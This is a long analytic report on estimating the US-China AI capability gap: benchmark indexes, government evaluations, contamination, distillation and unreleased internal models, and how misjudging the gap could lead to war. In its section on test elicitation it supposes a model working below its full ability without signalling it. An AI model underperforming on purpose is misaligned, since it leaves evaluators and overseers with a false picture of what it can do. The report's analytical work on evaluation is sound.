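# Measuring AI capability gaps between rival states, and how misjudging them could lead to war

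## The argument and the terms it uses

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government has commercial and military reasons to assess the other's systems. A government may demand more from a rival if it believes AI has strengthened its own armed forces, or fear what the rival will do later if it believes it is falling behind. The capability gap between two states is the difference between what their AI systems can do, which analysts express as a difference in test scores or as the number of months one state trails the other. No government can measure this gap directly, so several writers on international security worry that one or both sides could misjudge it badly enough to end up in a war that better information would have prevented.

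The worry concerns a chain of estimates. To work out what AI means for its prospects in a war, a government has to answer five questions, and each answer depends on the one before:

1. What has the rival built, including anything it keeps secret?
2. What can those systems do?
3. How far ahead or behind does that put the rival?
4. What is the difference worth in military power?
5. Who would win a war?

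An error at any link in the chain can affect a decision about war. Suppose a government tests its rival's published models and finds them eight months behind its own, but the rival has a better, unpublished model that is only two months behind. The testing was sound and only the first answer is wrong, but the government still uses the eight-month figure to estimate its military advantage, and then uses that estimate to judge who would win. It may then turn down a settlement that it would have accepted had it known the right figure.

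Errors can also enter late in the chain, since two governments might agree on how capable every model is and how many months one side lags, yet disagree about how much those months would matter in a fight over Taiwan. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, stresses how weak the fourth link is. It concludes that even a state that had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, would not automatically dominate its rivals. The state would have to apply the technology to particular valuable tasks at a tolerable cost, and sometimes the conversion into power might not work at all.

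If AI adds little to fighting power, a government can be half a year wrong about its rival's models and still be roughly right about the odds of victory. The argument therefore has to show both that the gap is hard to measure and that leaders believe it matters. Their belief need not be correct. Karl Mueller makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, and that an imaginary advantage can influence them as much as a real one.

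### Models, compute and release

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers run a training process that automatically adjusts the weights using huge quantities of data, and this process accounts for much of the expense.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models in existence at a given time. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) uses a similar definition, in which a frontier model can perform a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. The standard is relative, so a state whose models stay the same falls further behind whenever others improve theirs.

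Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and the word also refers to the chips that supply it. Developers use the same chips for research, training and running finished models for customers, so an observer cannot tell from the number of chips a country owns what it is training on them.

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on how its developer releases it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses "open-weight" for models whose parameters anyone can download and freely modify. A foreign intelligence service can run such a model on its own machines and test it for as long as it likes, although the developer may still withhold the training data and code. With a closed model, the developer sells access but keeps the weights, so outsiders can query the model but cannot examine its weights. An unreleased model is used or tested only inside the developer's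 organization. Outsiders cannot query or examine it, and they may not know that it exists.

China has organised its AI effort around open development and rapid deployment, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), while the top American models are proprietary. American analysts can therefore examine many of China's published models more closely than Chinese analysts can examine America's best. But American analysts cannot tell from a published model whether its developer has a better one.

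### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Analysts can count many missiles, aircraft and warships in satellite photographs, and a rival that wants twice as many has to build twice as many. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps describes nuclear systems as visible and countable, which suited them to treaties that each side could verify. AI has no equivalent of a missile count. Advances are held in datasets, private code and computer clusters that outsiders cannot access, and a developer can copy code, conceal it or show only selected parts.

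Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, add that military aircraft and ships differ recognisably from civilian ones, but the algorithms that organise a supply chain can also coordinate a swarm of drones. Even a complete list of a rival's models would not show which ones it uses for military purposes.

The analyst Paul Scharre draws a calmer conclusion from a similar observation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports his view that AI is a diffuse general-purpose technology rather than a countable weapon, and that military spending on it has grown far more slowly than in a real arms race. On this account, the competition between the United States and China looks more like an ordinary security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. This is somewhat reassuring about the pace of the competition,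 but a diffuse technology is hard to measure.

The contrast with missiles has limits, though. Governments have also misled each other about weapons that can be counted. The Soviet Union is said to have flown the same fighters over a parade more than once so that foreign observers would overestimate the fleet. Parts of AI are also fairly visible, since data centres are large buildings and companies publish test results to attract customers. Vaynman and Volpe assume that other governments will see breakthroughs towards AGI fairly clearly, because private firms lead the field and have commercial reasons to publicise what they achieve. They add that this visible commercial activity could serve as cover for military work. Their forecast dates from September 2025 and holds only as long as firms keep releasing their best models.

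### Three meanings of a gap

When officials and commentators speak of "the gap" between American and Chinese AI, they may mean any of three things.

"Capability gap" most commonly means the difference in quality between each side's best models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models on its own capability index. By that measure, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

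A gap can also be in quantity, meaning how much AI each side can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) illustrates this with a factory. A firm with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make it in large numbers or experiment with others. Similarly, a country with fewer chips can match its rival's best model by concentrating them on a single training run, but then be unable to run that model on the same scale. The commentary likens running AI systems to employees and estimates that the United States could field about ten times as many as China. Its chart gives the United States 77 per cent of the compute and China 12 per cent, a ratio nearer six. Both figures date from spring 2025. The discrepancy is small for the commentary's purpose, but large for a military planner who has to choose between the two ratios.

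The third meaning is military use, or how far each side's armed forces have put AI to work. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at a security company, said that once models are good enough, the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them to operational data and command systems. A three-month lead in model quality could then disappear quickly. This is one practitioner's judgement, not backed by any measurement. Quality can be roughly measured in months and quantity in chips, but military use has no comparable unit.

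A state can lead in one of these senses and trail in another. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the United States leads in software and in agentic models, which carry out tasks with some independence, while China leads in physical AI, such as robots. Two governments could therefore each conclude that they are ahead, even if both have their facts right. Washington might judge by models and chips, and Beijing by how widely its industries and armed forces use the AI they have. Better intelligence about models would do little to settle this disagreement, because the governments would still be using different measures.

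### Who makes the argument, and a reply to it

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) argues that misjudging AI capabilities could lead to war. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and the available assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Different parties will therefore reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, and two sides might go to war, each believing that its chances are good. One side may also have already broken into the other's computer networks, leaving the other government unaware, as it enters a confrontation, that its forces are compromised. A crisis would make these problems worse, because officials would have to judge all this under time pressure and amid floods of AI-generated data.

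The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence for its first step, that assessments are poor, is narrower than the conclusion. Rendall and colleagues cite research on the flaws of benchmarks, the standardised tests developers use to compare models. Those flaws affect anyone who relies on benchmark rankings, but they do not show how well an intelligence service with other sources can judge a rival. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, also say in passing that AI's capabilities are difficult to measure, and treat this as one way AI differs from nuclear weapons.

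In a September 2025 post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney notes that outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images and public records, but that it is far harder for them to find out which algorithms are running inside it. Delaney expects the difficulty to grow as developers keep their most advanced models internal for longer. AI development therefore involves a good deal of private information, meaning things that one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon identified private information as one reason why rational states may fail to reach a bargain and fight instead.

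Delaney also acknowledges that spies could reduce the uncertainty. A government with a few agents inside its rival's leading project would have a decent idea of what the project could do and what it planned. This limits the argument, though perhaps less than it appears to, because successful spying is secret. If one government knows the truth about its rival but the rival does not realize this, the two may still enter negotiations with different estimates of their relative strength.

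Readers of the post raised a different objection, that governments may not see AI as a threat in the first place. One expected even superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, to look from outside mostly like a benign commercial product. Its military uses would be almost invisible at first and grow gradually, so adversaries would react as they did to the spread of computers through armed forces rather than as they did to nuclear weapons. Another reader doubted that governments would believe superintelligence could give a rival a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues similarly concede that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

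The objection seems to fit Beijing better than Washington, where some official bodies have stopped regarding AI as ordinary software. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024 that the government set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for China but is not yet its central aim. Such indifference would make a government less likely to attack out of alarm, but it would not improve the government's estimates. A state that thinks of its rival's AI as a commercial product could underrate its usefulness in war.

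Misjudging AI could lead to war in two ways. Bargaining over present power could fail because two governments disagree about who would win today and so cannot agree on terms. Fear of future power could also lead a government to consider a preventive attack if it thinks its rival is about to become much stronger. Delaney regards this fear as the greater danger. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) also addresses it, and suggests that a lead of several months could bring a massive strategic advantage and provoke strikes on an adversary's AI infrastructure.

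The direction of a mistake matters as much as its size, because the same mistake can raise one of the two dangers and lower the other. A government that underrates its rival's AI will tend to bargain too boldly now and worry too little about what comes later. If it overrates the rival, it may well settle for worse terms than it needed to, but it also has more reason to consider striking before the rival advances further.

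## Estimating the gap from released models

Most public estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI come from tests of models that outsiders can use. An analyst runs the same tests on models from both countries, gives each model a score and converts the difference into months. That figure depends on several choices that people rarely mention when they quote it.

### From test scores to months

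The calculation has four steps:

1. Test models from both countries on the same benchmarks.
2. Merge the results into one scale, so that each model has a single score.
3. Take the best Chinese score on a given day and find when the best American model first reached it.
4. Count the months between the two dates.

The second step needs some statistics. Testers do not run every model on every benchmark, and 60 per cent on a hard test may be a better result than 90 per cent on an easy one, so a plain average can mislead. One solution comes from school examinations, where item response theory estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body known as CAISI, treats AI models as the students. In the formula that CAISI (2026) uses, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with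 probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and the fitted abilities become the models' scores.

The Epoch Capabilities Index also combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score and finds how long ago the leading American model's score was last no more than one point higher. Averaging these daily lags through the end of 2025 gives the seven-month lag. Epoch AI uses release dates, so the estimate excludes any time a model was in private use before its release.

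The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index. The best American model on the index that day, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, about five points higher. The lag is the time since an American model first reached Kimi K3's level. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2 in February, and its GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 on 5 March. The March model's lead over Kimi K3 is too large to count as a tie, so the lag is measured from 5 March. By this measure, Kimi K3 was 133 days behind, or a little over four months.

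The estimated lag is quite sensitive to small changes in the scores. If Kimi K3 had scored a quarter of a point more, GPT-5.4 Pro would have counted as its equal. The lag would then have been measured from 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and would have been under three months. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Even if the American scores were exactly right, that interval would allow any lag between about three months and just over five.

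The estimate also depends on the day chosen. On 15 July the best Chinese model on the index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and by the same rule it was seven months behind. One release cut the lag by more than two months overnight. After that the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so a graph of it has a sawtooth shape.

Old scores also change when Epoch AI updates the index. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scored 144.6 in the data behind the seven-month average and 146.5 in the data of September 2026. The model had not changed, but its score had risen by 1.9 points, which the American frontier takes more than a month and a half to gain.

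### Why points and months can move in opposite directions

A rough conversion skips the search through past releases. It divides the gap in points by the speed at which the frontier is rising:

lag in months ≈ 12 × (gap in points) / (points the frontier gains per year)

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, a seven-point gap represents six months of progress, but it would represent three months if the frontier rose twice as fast.

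If the frontier's rate of progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year while the gap widens from seven points to ten, the time lag falls from six months to a little over four. Officials would then report that China is falling behind or catching up depending on whether they measure the gap in points or in months.

A shorter lag in months has already coincided with a wider gap in capability. The longest lag Epoch AI found was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. American models had improved slowly in between, so a Chinese model level with GPT-4 was less than three points behind the best American model. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was only four months behind, but it trailed by five points.

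The rough conversion from points to months can also be wrong because new models arrive in jumps. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points and four months. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would convert to nearly seven months.

Which unit to use depends on the question. A government that wants to know who would do better in a war this year needs the difference in what the systems can do now, and points measure that more closely than months. If it wants to know how soon its rival will match what it has today, months are more useful but still imperfect. A lag shows how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the follower may need longer than that to make the same progress. If the leader gained seven points in six months but the follower gains only seven a year, the follower will need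 a full year to reach the leader's current level.

### The same models under other tests

CAISI tests Chinese models itself, running them on its own servers when their weights are public. In May 2026 it published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cyber attacks and mathematics. The model scored 800 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

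CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be roughly as good as GPT-5, and therefore about eight months behind. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the same model looked as good as American models that were only two months old. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical paper that it trailed the best models by about three to six months.

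Epoch AI's rule, applied to its September scores, gives a gap of six and a half months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Much of the difference from CAISI's figure comes from the rule's one-point tolerance. The model scored slightly below GPT-5, but the tolerance treats the two as level, so the gap is counted from October 2025 instead of August. Without the tolerance, Epoch AI's scores would give eight and a half months.

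CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the government's newest overall comparison. The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI found its general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, but on cyber tasks it matched a model only four months old. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between that of two Anthropic models from April and May, but on CAISI's own private software test, it was significantly weaker than an Anthropic model from February.

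A few weeks later, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 on cyber tasks only. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a test of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, Kimi K3 never became able to run arbitrary code on the target. The leading models did so in 20 of 41 attempts on average.

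These results are weaker than the model's general reputation would suggest. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. The cyber assessment is preliminary, and its overall score for Kimi K3 rests on a single benchmark, so it does not show that the model is weak in general. But military planners may well care more about breaking into networks than about average ability, and the gap looked much wider on that task than on the general index.

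Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking platform whose rankings the press often quotes, builds its index differently. Early in 2026 the index was a weighted average of ten evaluations, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, and Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 50 on it. By November the platform had changed its method, and the best Chinese model, the much newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. Chinese models had not become worse since GLM-5, but harder tests lower every score in an average of this kind, so nobody can calculate a lag by comparing scores from before and after the change.

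### The estimates of 2026

Estimates of the U.S.-China gap published in 2026 ran from a few weeks to a year and a half. PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* quotes an email from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, who gave the widest range. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) describes a forum where Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave a figure. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a number from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that sounds much smaller.

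| Estimate | When | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 18 months | January | Sheehan, in PolitiFact | Time a Chinese company needs to match the best new American model |
| About 8 months | May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's own set of tests |
| About 6 months | October | Sullivan, in The Harvard Crimson | A personal judgement of the overall American lead |
| About 3 per cent | October | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Difference in performance after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash |
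| 2 to 3 months | October | Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, in China Daily | A personal judgement of large models since DeepSeek's breakthrough |
| 6 to 7 months | By November | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | Z.ai's GLM 5.3 against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Up to 9 months | November | Tom's Hardware | A projection, if new restrictions slow Chinese developers |

A percentage gap means little unless the reader knows the scale, so the 3 per cent figure need not contradict the rest. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 was about 3 per cent below Claude Fable 5 in July, which amounted to a lag of more than four months. GPT-4, which is more than three years old, is only 22 per cent below Claude Fable 5 on that index, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 37 per cent below GPT-5.5. Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 15 per cent earlier in the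 year and 9 per cent in May. Those figures are evidence that the gap was narrowing on Bloomberg's own measure, but converting them into months requires knowing how fast the leaders improve on that measure.

Sheehan's range is wide partly because he estimated how long a Chinese company takes to match each new leading American model, and some American releases are much bigger jumps than others. Sullivan instead gave a single round number for the present lead, with no method. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also said six months in January, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. This agreement is reassuring, but perhaps less than it looks, because experts who follow the field read the same few indexes.

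Timing explains some of the lowest figures. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported in late July that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article. At the time, Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released better models. An estimate of the gap made in the week of a Chinese release will nearly always be lower than one made two months later.

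The estimated gap for GLM 5.3 depends on which Anthropic model it is compared with. When Zhipu released GLM 5.3 in August, it said the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Epoch AI compared GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 and found a gap of six to seven months. Tom's Hardware, which reports that comparison, says the gap has probably widened since, because Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2.

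The nine-month figure is a forecast. Tom's Hardware starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and argues that the lag could reach nine if Chinese developers lose rented computing power and can no longer copy from American models. A reader who mistook the forecast for a measurement would conclude that China had fallen several months further behind between September and November.

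Most estimates that compare strong models on a broad set of tests put the gap between four and eight months. That range is narrow enough for many commercial purposes, but for a government deciding whether it has time to act before a rival catches up, the high estimate allows twice as long as the low one.

Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind for the past year, but Americans still describe China as catching up or even winning. Some suspect that the benchmarks miss something, or that China has a hidden advantage that will soon speed up its progress. Qian thinks this anxiety is mostly unfounded. If so, American leaders could overrate China even with good measurements.

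### What can distort the tests

All these estimates assume that a test score reflects what a model can do. That assumption fails under contamination, when the model's training data include the test questions or close copies of them. The model can then recall answers it could not have worked out, which inflates its score. CAISI therefore includes tests that developers have not seen. On a public test of fixing software faults, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 81 per cent. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 78.

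DeepSeek may have trained on the public test, but the difference in scores does not prove it. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same pattern, with 73 per cent on the public test and 41 on the private one. PortBench may be harder, and so better at separating strong models from middling ones.

Developers can also raise their scores without any leaked questions. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many laboratories routinely buy training data that resembles the benchmarks on which they trail. Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public rankings than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because its shares trade in Hong Kong and a good ranking raises their price. Training on such data makes a model better at the tested tasks, but its score then exaggerates how good it is at everything else.

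A saturated benchmark has the opposite weakness. The best models all score close to full marks, so it no longer distinguishes them. On three mathematics tests in CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 and nearly all the American models scored between 95 and 99 per cent. On one of the tests, GLM-5.2 scored higher than Anthropic's Mythos Preview, even though Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on PortBench. An index that relies heavily on saturated tests will make rivals look closer than they are.

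Testers can also fail to draw out what a model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools and on how much text the model may produce. CAISI says that, for such reasons, its scores on the public software test tend to be lower than those of other testers. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's own results to check that it had set the model up properly. In principle, even a model's owner could underrate it if the model worked below its full ability on certain tasks and gave no sign of doing so.

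Governments could score the same model differently because some have more access to it than others. CAISI tested the general and cyber abilities of American models with some safeguards switched off, so that the models would refuse fewer tasks. A Chinese agency limited to the public versions, which keep those safeguards on, would probably meet more refusals and, unless it allowed for them, would underrate what the models could do for the American government.

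### Distillation

A developer can also raise its scores by distillation, which means sending many questions to a stronger model and training its own model to produce similar answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities independently.

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a statement that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In November a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation.

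The word "apparent" in the committee's finding could mislead, because a model that learned to write software from an American model can still write software, and an army could use it whatever its origin. Distillation leaves the present score valid but makes it a poor guide to what the developer could achieve alone. If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, they will find it hard to overtake the models they copy, and cutting off their access should increase their lag.

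American companies have begun to run that experiment. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and developers now hide more of their models' reasoning. If Chinese AI progress slows, it will be hard to tell whether these defences caused it, because Washington tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time.

Copied ability may also be uneven, since a model learns best what its developer thought to ask the original model about. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on cyber exploits than on general tests. But a developer that gave cyber work a low priority would get much the same results.

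## Unreleased models and the incentive to hide or exaggerate

Nearly all the 2026 estimates compare publicly available models. But developers finish a model weeks or months before they release it, and they never release some models. If American and Chinese developers wait for different lengths of time, the gap between the two sides' best systems will be larger or smaller than the gap between their public models.

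### How release delays change the gap

An analyst who knew the delays could correct for them with one line of arithmetic:

real gap = public gap + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the follower releases a model on 1 December that is as good as one the leader released on 1 June, so the public gap is six months. If the leader held its model back for five months and the follower for one, the leader reached that level on 1 January and the follower on 1 November, so the real gap is ten months. If the delays were reversed, the leader reached it on 1 May and the follower on 1 July, so the real gap is two months. An outsider who sees only release dates would report six months in both cases. If the follower's delay were more than six months longer than the leader's, the follower would be ahead.

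GPT-4 had a delay of this size. OpenAI finished its main training in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Epoch AI found that the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 was released 14 months after it. Measured from the end of each model's main training, the lag would be roughly 21 months, minus the time the Chinese developer held its own model before release. The figure is rough because developers keep testing and adjusting a model after its main training, and the August version of GPT-4 differed slightly from the released one.

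The formula assumes that every model is eventually released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that was apparently more powerful than its best released model and that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described it as one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains, but its staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data. A model like this has no release date, so it never enters a public comparison.

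Developers can also release a weaker version of a model than the one they have. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI said it would release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. A foreign tester with an ordinary account would have underrated what Astra could do in a cyber attack.

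Governments may have versions of AI models that ordinary customers never see. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, under a $200 million contract from July 2025, according to The Cipher Brief. After the Defense Department fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, OpenAI announced within hours that it would supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026). These deals show that American agencies run such models out of public view, but not that the classified versions are stronger than the commercial ones.

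When a company releases a model late, observers abroad cannot easily tell whether it is hiding a finished model or has been unable to finish one. Tom's Hardware reports, for example, that Zhipu has delayed its releases because it lost access to advanced chips.

### What outsiders know about American internal models

In November 2026 more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described models far more powerful than anything the two companies had released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and that some people at the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, tests of public models would reveal less and less about how capable American companies' best models are. AI Futures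 Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* describes an extreme case of this from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI progress take off.

"Far more powerful" is not a measurement, and anonymous employees who are worried about safety may stress how powerful the models are. But public evidence supports their claim. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other proofs. Mathematicians anywhere can check a proof, so a rival government can learn from these results that the hidden models are at least this good at mathematics. The proofs don't show how good the models are at other things or how long the companies have had them.

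The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research with the company's consent. It saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in the research. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

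METR's report covers Model 2 and three other unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September and Model 4 in September to October, and the remaining model dates from 2022. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These estimates come from informal polls and interviews, which METR finds hard to interpret.

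Someone who looked only at released models could have missed the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Adding the internal models rules out that explanation and raises the estimated rate since October 2025 from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

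When AI progress speeds up, the same delay in releasing a model hides more progress. Epoch AI measured frontier progress at 14 points a year, so a three-month delay hides three and a half points. At twice that rate, it would hide seven. The gap between the models American companies have and the ones they sell could therefore double even if the companies wait no longer to release them. METR studied only Anthropic, though, so its findings don't show whether Chinese developers have also sped up.

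Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, and it said that they did. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

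Anthropic expressed more uncertainty in the private version of an earlier report than in the public one. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly be above two. METR read both versions, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

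The American government may be missing some of this information too. McCandlish concedes that policymakers struggle to judge the pace from outside the companies, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report. If private companies hold the best evidence of a country's strength, its government could misjudge its own position as well as its rival's. Accounts of misjudgment between states usually assume that each government at least knows its own strength.

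### Unreleased Chinese models

Much less is known about what Chinese developers keep back. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not publicly available, and that the actual gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. He did not name the models or say how good they are. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. No Chinese company took part, and there is no Chinese counterpart to METR's work.

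The pace of Chinese releases suggests that companies release models soon after finishing them. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* counts 16 Chinese models in a month when the head of Anthropic was urging the industry to slow down. A DeepSeek engineer rejected the appeal, saying he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. Companies that release this often are probably not holding back many finished models, although they could still be keeping a better one in reserve.

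This may be changing. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed export limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading too much into Xi Jinping's praise of open source that month, because the same speech called for AI to remain secure and controllable. In October the commerce ministry proposed new export controls that cover AI. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies while the rules are in draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets this as a way for Beijing to gather data before deciding what to license, which suggests that the Chinese government does not have a full picture of its own industry either.

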